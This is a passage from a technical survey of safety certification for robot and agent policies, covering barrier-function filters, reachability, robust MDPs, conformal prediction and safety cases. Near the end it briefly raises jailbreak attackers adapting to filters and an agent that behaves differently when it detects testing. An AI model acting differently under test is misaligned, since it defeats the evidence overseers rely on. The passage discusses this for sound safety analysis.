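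Suppose the sensor reads 5 cm too far. At a true distance of 0.2 m, the filter calculates a margin of 5 cm and lets the robot continue. The robot settles at 0.15 m, which breaks the guarantee even though every calculated margin was positive. If developers know that the error never exceeds 5 cm, they can set the limit to 0.25 m and restore the guarantee. The robot may then stop up to 10 cm earlier than necessary, because the sensor could also read 5 cm too near.

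An obstacle's motion can cause the same failure. If the obstacle approaches at 5 cm/s and the filter treats it as stationary, the robot starts to back away only after the distance falls below 0.2 m, and the distance again settles at 0.15 m. Adding the obstacle's speed to the condition fixes this, provided the robot can measure that speed and retreat fast enough.

### Reachability and temporal-logic shields

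A robot that cannot change speed instantly needs a filter that predicts further ahead. At 1 m/s with a maximum braking rate of 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 m to stop. If only 0.1 m of margin remains, the robot has not yet violated the safety constraint, but no action can prevent it from doing so.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds such states. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, describe the method for a system whose next state is f(s,a). Let h(s) be the present margin, and let V(s) be the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from state s. Then

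$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

This is a Bellman equation that uses the worst moment instead of the sum of rewards. In the braking example, V is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 m, so the robot will overshoot by 15 cm. The states with negative V form the backward reachable set, from which failure is unavoidable. A filter lets the policy act if the next state's V is zero or more, and otherwise takes the safest action.

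The difficulty is again the number of states. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven velocities. With 50 values for each, a table would need about 6 × 10²³ entries.

A temporal-logic shield enforces rules about the order of events, such as "after touching raw meat, wash the gripper before touching a plate". For this rule, the shield adds a bit to the state that records whether the gripper is dirty, and stops the robot from touching plates while it is. Shields also block actions that make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a robot must not run out of charge away from its dock, and moving one square uses one unit of charge. If it is three squares from the dock with four units left, the shield stops it from moving another square away, because it would then be four squares away with only three units.

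Shielding works only for rules that a robot can break within a finite time. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) uses the example of a warehouse robot that must "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions". A shield can block an action that would cause a collision, but no single delay violates the requirement to deliver eventually. A shield also needs an explicit model of every part of the environment that affects safety.

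### Filters on vision-language-action policies

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier-function layer to such a policy without retraining it:

1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, names the one object that is most likely to obstruct the arm.
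2. A detector and depth cameras locate this object, and the software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it.
3. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h measures the separation between the two.
4. At each step, the layer makes the smallest change to the policy's movement that satisfies the barrier condition.

They proved that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the layer has identified it correctly and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the gripper and the obstacle. To test the method, they built SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenarios with everyday objects in the robot's way. They ran each scenario 50 times with π0.5, a widely used VLA model, as the policy.

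The layer raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered policy often knocked over objects that then hid its target. But success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% in the longest tasks. Avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to places that are rare in the training data, such as unusually high positions, where the policy may behave erratically. The filter's proof covers collisions but not the policy's ability to recover and finish the task.

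This first filter located the obstacle only once and protected only the gripper. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks objects throughout the run. Its filter uses one of the policy's attention heads, a part of the network that weighs different areas of the image, to identify the object the robot is supposed to touch. It treats every other object as an obstacle. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) places five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm and uses the camera image to follow a moving hazard.

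Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole arm and anything it holds. They calculate h directly from a map of occupied space by solving Poisson's equation, which makes h zero on every obstacle surface and positive in the free space between them. For example, in a one-dimensional corridor from 0 to 1, one solution is h = x(1 − x), which is zero at both walls and largest in the middle. To cover the arm's whole surface with a finite number of points, they enlarge the obstacles by the spacing between the points.

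The table shows simulation results for π0.5 with and without each filter. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over their four groups of tasks.

| Filter | Test | Runs with a collision | Task success | What the safety argument needs from perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1,600 runs, still obstacles | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | The right obstacle, fully enclosed |
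| Park and colleagues | Moving obstacles | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | The right target, and accurate tracking of everything else |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Six conditions of 624 runs, five with moving hazards | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | The exact position and shape of a hazard that stays still |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 1,600 runs, still obstacles | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | A map that never underestimates an obstacle |

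The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers counted collisions differently. When Wilkinson and colleagues ran the VLSA layer under their own rules, it had collisions in 27.0% of runs and completed 68.1% of tasks. Their filter was much safer but completed fewer tasks. The two systems succeeded without a collision in a similar share of runs, 52.1% for their filter and 54.4% for the VLSA layer. Protecting the held object made a large difference, as their filter had collisions in 23.3% of runs without this protection.

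### Why filtered robots still collide

Hu and colleagues blame most of the remaining collisions on perception and on parts of the arm that their filter does not protect. Agarwal and Raghunathan's experiments suggest that better perception would help less than this explanation implies. When a hazard moved 300 mm away during the run, the unfiltered policy disturbed it in 46.0% of runs and the filtered policy in 22.4%. Giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion lowered the filtered policy's rate only to 18.4%.

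Several other assumptions fail in that system. The filter predicts how the arm's links will move, but the arm's controller may move them differently. The filter holds each command for a twentieth of a second, during which the hazard can move, and the barrier condition doesn't include the hazard's speed. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore present the reduction in collisions as an experimental result that the proof doesn't cover.

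A filter also needs a safe action to fall back on. If no action satisfies every condition, Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter lets the policy's original action through. Park and colleagues stop the arm instead, which is safer near a still object but may not help if something is moving towards the arm.

Park and colleagues call their barrier condition a practical safety margin instead of a formal certificate because it adds together two conditions, which place the gripper and the obstacle on opposite sides of a plane. Adding them does not weaken the guarantee. If the sum is zero or more, one can always slide the plane to a position where both conditions hold, so the ellipsoids representing the gripper and the obstacle cannot overlap. The guarantee is weaker than a formal certificate because the filter uses a linear approximation of how the margin will change, the ellipsoids may not fit the real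 objects, and the arm may not follow the command exactly.

Position errors reduce the filter's practical benefit gradually. Agarwal and Raghunathan moved the hazard's ellipsoid away from its true position and found that the filter kept 92% of its collision reduction with a 25 mm error and 73% with a 50 mm error. A 50 mm error can therefore invalidate a proof while leaving most of the practical benefit. On a physical arm, the filter reduced the runs in which the arm touched the hazard from 11 out of 16 to 3 out of 16, and completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. These results are encouraging, but 16 runs are far too few to establish that contact is rare.

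Training on safe demonstrations is an alternative to filtering. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests VLA models in scenes generated automatically by a pipeline that also produces collision-free demonstrations for training. More varied training data made the models safer, but some still planned poor movements or misunderstood the instruction's requirements. The benchmark runs only in simulation. Its training data focus on safe behaviour, so a policy may see few examples of how to recover from a dangerous position, as with other perfect demonstrations.

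### Filters that learn a written rule

An ellipsoid can represent a rule against hitting a milk carton, but not one against spilling the milk. To make filters more flexible, Tabbara and colleagues used RL to train one that estimates a reachability value from camera images and a written rule such as "avoid the milk box". The filter blocks any action whose estimated value is too low.

The filter was tested on 50 scenes per task, with simple controllers that ignored the rule. In a block-moving task, it reduced collisions from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%.

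Perception errors explain only some of the collisions. When the filter received exact object positions instead of images, collisions fell to 48% in the wiping task but stayed at 46% in the block task, so the learned value function was unreliable even without perception errors. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their filter does not guarantee compliance with the rule. The filter relies on a neural network trained towards Bellman targets, so the problems of value learning with neural networks affect the safety component as well as the policy.

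The filter did respond to the wording of the rule. In separate tests of the block task, the robot touched the named obstacle in 26% of runs and an object that the rule didn't mention in 74%. With objects that were absent from training, the rates were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished the named obstacle from the unmentioned object.

Someone also has to define failure during training. Tabbara and colleagues defined it using measured distances, because the vision-language models they tested classified scenes poorly. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly identified 95.2% of the safe scenes but only 56.4% of the failures. Another model detected 85.6% of the failures but misclassified nearly two thirds of the safe scenes as failures.

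### Software and language agents

A robot's safety filter relies on a state that sensors can measure, equations for how that state changes, and an agreed set of unsafe states. For a software agent, the relevant state may include files on other computers and what a customer already knows. No equation predicts how that customer will react to an email. Whether the email is harmful may depend on who receives it, what they were promised and whether its contents are true.

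An agent's actions also differ from a robot's. A barrier function works well for a robot arm because the arm can slow down as it approaches an obstacle. An agent cannot send a confidential document gradually, and the harm may happen in a single irreversible step. There is also no obvious way to measure which safe email is closest to the one the agent wrote. Replacing a few words might leave the email harmful, while deleting the whole message might cause a different problem.

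Stronger guarantees are possible for narrow rules. If an operating system correctly denies an agent permission to write outside one folder, the agent cannot change files elsewhere, whatever actions its policy selects. This is a simple shield whose unsafe set is the set of forbidden operations. A filter that only searches the agent's commands for the word "delete" is much weaker, because a script with a harmless name could still delete files. Even correct permissions don't prevent the agent from writing something false or damaging inside the folder.

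Written rules can also be ambiguous. Tabbara and colleagues tested an instruction to grasp a cube of a certain colour when the scene contained only a cylinder of that colour. The user might want the robot to take the cylinder or to do nothing, and someone must decide which before anyone can prove that the robot complied. Language agents often face this problem because users seldom specify every exception to their requests.

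### Verified foundation world models

Delgrange proposes that agents should learn the missing model themselves, in a form that software can check. A foundation world model would be a reusable representation of many environments, with an estimate of how reliable each part is. The proposal has four components:

- **Rewards from specifications.** A formal rule for the task generates the reward.
- **Verification during learning.** A checker tests the policy against the current model and can reject risky updates.
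- **Calibration.** The agent continually estimates how far its model differs from the real environment.
- **New models during use.** When the agent meets something unfamiliar, a language model writes a small program that describes it. A checker looks for violations, and the language model revises the program.

In the warehouse example, the robot might find a shortcut that looks safe only because its training data contain no forklifts there. The calibration component should mark this route as uncertified until the robot has more data. If a corridor is blocked, the language model would revise the task's specification and write a new model for the checker.

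The proposal rightly treats the model's error as part of the guarantee, but it needs a very accurate model. Suppose the model's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most ε at each step, measured by total variation distance. The real chance of a violation within H steps can then exceed the certified chance by up to Hε. If a checker certifies a 1% risk over 1,000 steps, this bound guarantees a real risk of at most 2% only if ε is at most 0.00001. Estimating the probability of a coin toss that precisely takes about 2.5 billion tosses, and a robot would need comparable accuracy wherever it might go. Assumptions about the environment's structure could reduce the amount of data needed, but they would also need to be justified.

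Collecting the data may also be dangerous. The robot can't learn how often forklifts use the shortcut unless it goes there, watches from a distance or gets the information from someone else. Delgrange suggests building on safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it beats the old one under every model that fits the data. These methods work best on small problems with a lot of recorded data. An extension to deep RL exists, but Delgrange says it does not yet offer a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

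The strength of a guarantee also depends on the logic used to specify it. Delgrange recommends discounted logics because an agent can learn to satisfy them from a limited amount of data, which is generally impossible for standard temporal logic. But discounting gives less weight to violations in the distant future, as it does in constrained MDPs, so satisfying a discounted rule is a weaker guarantee than never causing a collision.

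The paper contains no experiments. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that checking them may be slow, and that errors in the model or the specification may grow as the agent revises either one. Even if a checker proves that a program satisfies its specification, it cannot establish that a language model has correctly translated what the user wanted.

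## What can be certified when deployment differs from training?

Developers can certify a policy for changed conditions in two ways. They can assume a limit on how much the environment will change and prove a worst-case result within it, or they can test the policy on random samples of the conditions it will meet. Either may be practical for a robot arm on one production line. For an open-ended agent, nobody knows how to specify that limit or draw representative samples, so most guarantees no longer hold under distribution shift, when the situations met in use differ from those seen in training.

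### Planning for the worst environment

A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every set of probabilities that the designer considers possible. The policy maximises its return R in the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P)$$

Suppose the cleaning robot's battery runs down with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 per hour, instead of exactly 0.5. At γ = 0.9, a robot that starts Low and always recharges earns at least 5.52 points, compared with 5 points from limping on. If the probability could be as high as 0.95, recharging would guarantee only 4.85 points, so the robust policy would be to limp on. If the probability were actually 0.5, that policy would earn 1.21 points less than recharging.

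Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the Bellman update remains a contraction. The robust update is

$$(Tv)(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

The classical proof that value iteration converges still works, and gives the same rate, because taking the minimum over environments, like taking the maximum over actions, cannot widen the gap between two sets of look-ahead values.

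The contraction holds for any closed uncertainty set, but its fixed point is the true worst-case value only under s-rectangularity, which means that the transition probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. Suppose a drone is equally likely to have a delivery to the east or to the west, and an unknown wind helps one journey and hinders the other. It succeeds with probability p going east and 1 − p going west, so its average success rate is one half whatever the wind. The Bellman update assumes the worst wind separately for each journey, with p = 0 going east and p = 1 going west, and so gives a value of zero.

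Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof in which the agent earns a reward in only one state, and the worst environment keeps it away from that state for as long as possible. The longest possible delay is a route that visits every other state exactly once before returning. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that approximating the worst-case cost is NP-hard in general. Much of the theory and many applications therefore assume that the worst case is independent for each state *and* action, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains.

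Memory can also improve the worst case. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a rewarding state and the other to a state with no reward, and the uncertainty set contains two environments that differ in which action is which. A memoryless policy can do no better than toss a coin at each choice, which guarantees 2.37 points at γ = 0.9. A policy that tosses a coin only for the first choice, then repeats that action if it succeeded and switches if it failed, guarantees 4.29. This is encouraging for foundation agents that take their history as input. But the advantage disappears if the set also contains an environment where both actions succeed half the time, because the agent has nothing to learn there.

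### Why nobody can write the set for an open-ended agent

Designers usually estimate each state's transition probabilities from data, then include all distributions within a chosen distance of that estimate in the uncertainty set. An open-ended agent's states are histories, and nearly all possible histories are missing from the data, so almost no state has an estimate to start from. The distance is also a guess, since nobody knows how much a website's behaviour will change by next year.

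The distance used to define an uncertainty set can exclude the events that matter. The KL divergence from the real distribution to the estimate is infinite if the estimate gives zero probability to something that can happen, so a set with a finite KL radius excludes every distribution that allows such an event. Widening the set to include every conceivable event makes it useless, because if any command might erase a disk, the robust policy may be to issue no commands.

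A more compact approach describes all transitions with a few shared factors, each with its own independent uncertainty. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* includes this form, called r-rectangularity, among those that allow efficient computation. The designer then has to bound a few factors instead of every state, but must already know which factors determine how the environment behaves.

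### Uncertain preferences in post-training

A narrower uncertainty set is easier to specify. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) considers only errors in the feedback a model receives during post-training. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person or a reward model picks the better one. The paper assumes the probability of each preference may be wrong by up to ρ. At ρ = 0.05, for example, a response that wins 60% of comparisons in training might have a true win rate between 55% and 65%.

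The worst case has an exact formula. Let h be the amount by which the log probability of the first response has changed since the start of training, minus the same change for the second response.

1. The loss is −log σ(βh) if the first response wins and −log σ(−βh) if the second wins, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and β is a constant.
2. These two losses differ by exactly βh.
3. Moving the preference probability by ρ in the harmful direction therefore raises the expected loss by ρβ|h|.

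The robust objective is the ordinary loss plus the average of ρβ|h|. This extra term discourages the model from distinguishing strongly between responses when the feedback might be wrong.

The convergence theorem assumes a finite set of responses and log-linear policies over fixed features. It guarantees only that training reaches a point close to one where the robust objective is nearly flat. A policy can be far from optimal where the gradient almost vanishes, as the 1,000-state chain showed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the real size of the error is unknown in practice, so developers have to choose ρ by validation.

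The experiment used 12 candidate responses per prompt and seven features. The robust method lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932, but it raised the loss under the true preferences from 0.6923 to 0.6931. A model that has learned no preferences has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.6931. The robust policy was insensitive to bad feedback because it had learned almost nothing from any feedback. The average size of h was only 0.0025, so the policy had barely moved from its starting point.

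### Training for the worst responses

Average reward can hide rare harm even when the feedback is correct. Suppose each of a model's responses earns 1 point with probability 0.95 and loses 10 with probability 0.05. The average is 0.45, slightly better than a response that always earns 0.4. But the worst tenth of the model's responses average −4.5 points. This tail average is the conditional value at risk at level α = 0.1, the measure that *TRC* uses for robot costs.

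Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model for many values of α, so that a user can choose the degree of caution later. For rewards Z, they use the identity

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

A small network predicts the threshold η that separates the bad tail from the rest, and training adjusts this network and the policy together. Under the theorem's assumptions, the algorithm converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

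A separate theorem covers levels of caution between those used in training. If the policy is within ε of the best at every trained level, its shortfall at any level in between is at most ε + 2Lw, where w is the largest gap between trained levels and L is a constant. However, convergence to a stationary point does not establish that the policy is within ε of the best, which the theorem assumes.

In tests, the method came close to separately trained models. Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a small language model, at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and measured how safe its responses were. At the untrained level 0.2, it scored 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained for that level and 5.57 for one trained at 0.9. These scores come from a learned cost model, which may be wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have no general rule for choosing α.

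Even this objective can miss very rare failures. At α = 0.1, a response that occurs once in 10,000 attempts makes up only a thousandth of the tail. The objective also averages over the training prompts, so it gives no guarantee for a new kind of request.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Testing can certify a policy without any theorem about how developers trained it. If a policy fails with probability p on each independent trial, it passes N trials with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence:

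$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If there are no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. This bound holds for any network and doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities.

A 1% failure rate may be far too high for an agent that works all day. Over 100 independent tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Certifying a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At one minute per trial, that is nearly six years of continuous testing for a single robot. If the robot failed once, the same certificate would take about 4.7 million trials in total.

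Trials also lose their value if developers use them to select a policy. A policy with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials by luck. If developers test 20 such policies separately, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers need fresh trials for the policy they select, or a stricter test for every candidate.

### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation accounts for using the same data to choose a decision and to certify it. If an engineer sets a robot's speed limit to the highest value that would have avoided a collision in every recorded scenario, the certificate must allow for the limit having been chosen to fit those scenarios.

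Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, state the standard result for convex problems with a unique solution. Suppose the decision consists of d numbers and the engineer has N scenarios. With confidence 1 − β, the decision's chance of violating the constraint in a new scenario is at most ε if

$$\beta \;\ge\; \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}\,(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}\,\varepsilon^{k}$$

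For a single speed limit, d is 1 and the condition is (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, so about 300 scenarios are again enough for a 1% violation rate at 95% confidence. A controller with ten adjustable settings needs about 1,570 scenarios for the same rate and confidence.

The theorem works because at most d scenarios determine the solution to a convex problem. In the speed-limit example, only the most restrictive scenario matters. Choosing a neural network's weights is not a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't apply. Even if it did, a billion weights would require about 100 billion scenarios for a 1% violation rate. Engineers can still use the method to choose a few settings around a fixed network, such as a speed limit or the margin in a safety filter.

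### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to build KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should consult a person. A robot might face this decision when told to put "the bowl" in the microwave if there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

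1. A language model proposes four possible plans, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from calibration scenarios in which people have labelled the correct plan. With 99 scenarios and a target of 90%, the system ranks the scenarios by the model's confidence in the correct plan and uses the 90th highest score as the threshold. If a new scenario comes from the same distribution, the score of its correct plan is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so that plan meets the threshold with probability at least 90%. If the threshold is 0.2 and the two bowls score 0.45 and 0.40, both meet it, and the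 robot asks which one to use.

The guarantee holds even when the language model's confidence scores are inaccurate, because the robot then asks for help more often. In kitchen tasks with a target success rate of 85%, Ren and colleagues found that the robot reached the right plan 87% of the time with either GPT-3.5 or PaLM-2L, but it needed help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM-2L.

In tasks with several steps, an action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent samples. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one data point, which resembles counting bad runs instead of bad steps in behaviour cloning. They calibrate on the model's lowest confidence in a correct action at any step. If that lowest confidence meets the threshold, the correct action is in the set at every step, and the person can keep the robot on the correct path.

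In a food-sorting test with a target of 75%, the robot made correct plans in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, asking for help in 92%. Without help, it completed the task in 38% of trials.

The certificate assumes that people answer correctly, the text describes the scene accurately and the robot can carry out the chosen plan. In the kitchen tests, 87% of the robot's plans were right, but it completed only about three quarters of the tasks. The success rate is also an average over scenarios, so a robot that handles common requests perfectly could meet an 85% target while failing every request of a rarer kind.

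### When the test no longer matches use

Trial counts, scenario optimisation and conformal prediction all require test samples from the conditions of use. Suppose 300 trials without a failure bound the failure rate on familiar tasks at 1%, but 5% of the tasks in use are of a new kind. The bound on the overall failure rate is then almost 6%, because the policy might fail on every new task. More trials on familiar tasks can't reduce this bound below 5%.

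Generalist robot policies can be very sensitive to such changes. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues varied simulated tasks in seven ways, including object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and the policies were especially sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting position. Rewording the instructions had little effect, but further tests showed that the policies tended to ignore instructions altogether, so changing only the wording would have made them look robust.

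Developers can include changes such as moved cameras in their tests and certify the average success rate over the resulting mixture. But the certificate depends on how often each change occurs in use. If cameras were moved in 1% of the tests, the certificate would not cover a factory that moved all its cameras at once.

### When a policy changes its own data

Deploying a policy can also change the conditions that developers sampled. If a filter blocks one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a language model ignore its safeguards), attackers will try another. Developers therefore can't certify a new filter with prompts collected under the old one.

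Zhu and Han study a procedure in which developers deploy a filter, collect the prompts it attracts, choose the best filter for those prompts, and repeat. The aim is to find a filter that is still the best choice for the attacks it provokes.

Their proof requires that changing the current filter by some amount changes the next choice by at most K times that amount, with K below 1. At K = 0.5, each round at least halves the distance from the solution, so ten rounds reduce it at least a thousandfold. K is larger when attackers react more strongly, and the theorem gives no guarantee once K reaches 1. Zhu and Han prove that the method converges with probability 1 if the number of samples per round grows and convexity and other regularity conditions hold. In a numerical example, a filter and the attacks against it settled into an equilibrium.

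The developers do not need a model of the attackers, but a given filter must always attract the same distribution of attacks. If someone publishes a new attack technique, that distribution changes and the developers have to start again. The resulting filter also may not be the best overall, because each round takes the present attacks as fixed and ignores how the next filter will change them.

### Is testing enough without a theorem?

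Developers have good reason to rely on tests, because a test runs the real network with its real sensors and software, while most theorems in this field describe a simplified policy. When mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, 300 representative trials are more useful to a developer than a regret bound that becomes meaningful only after 500,000 episodes.

The argument is much weaker for rare and severe failures, because the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate and every retrained policy needs new trials. An agent may also behave differently if its input reveals that it is being tested. The trials would then not be samples from the conditions of use, so the statistical bound would not apply.

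Theorems can reduce the number of trials needed to certify a system. Suppose harm occurs only if the policy proposes a dangerous action and a safety filter then fails to stop it. If these failures are independent and each has a probability of at most one in a thousand, the probability of harm is at most one in a million. Testing each part takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, compared with 3 million for the whole system, although the confidence that both failure rates are within their limits is then only about 90%. The calculation depends on independence. If the policy and the filter share a camera whose faults defeat both of them once in 10,000 tasks, the risk is at least 100 times the one-in-a-million target.

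A safety case sets out such reasoning so that others can check it. It is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and railways. For a mobile robot, the argument might use a barrier-function proof that the robot avoids collisions if its distance readings are accurate to within 5 cm. Trials would test whether the readings are that accurate, and an operating rule would keep the robot out of places where nobody has tested them.

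Developers of foundation agents can require a safety case before they release a model or continue a training run. The case for continuing a run might rest on the permissions that confine the unfinished agent instead of on its behaviour, which changes with every update. Developers then do not have to certify each version of the policy, but the case covers only the routes to harm that its authors have listed. If they forgot a service that connects to an outside network, the agent could still reach that network, even if the proofs about every other route are correct.
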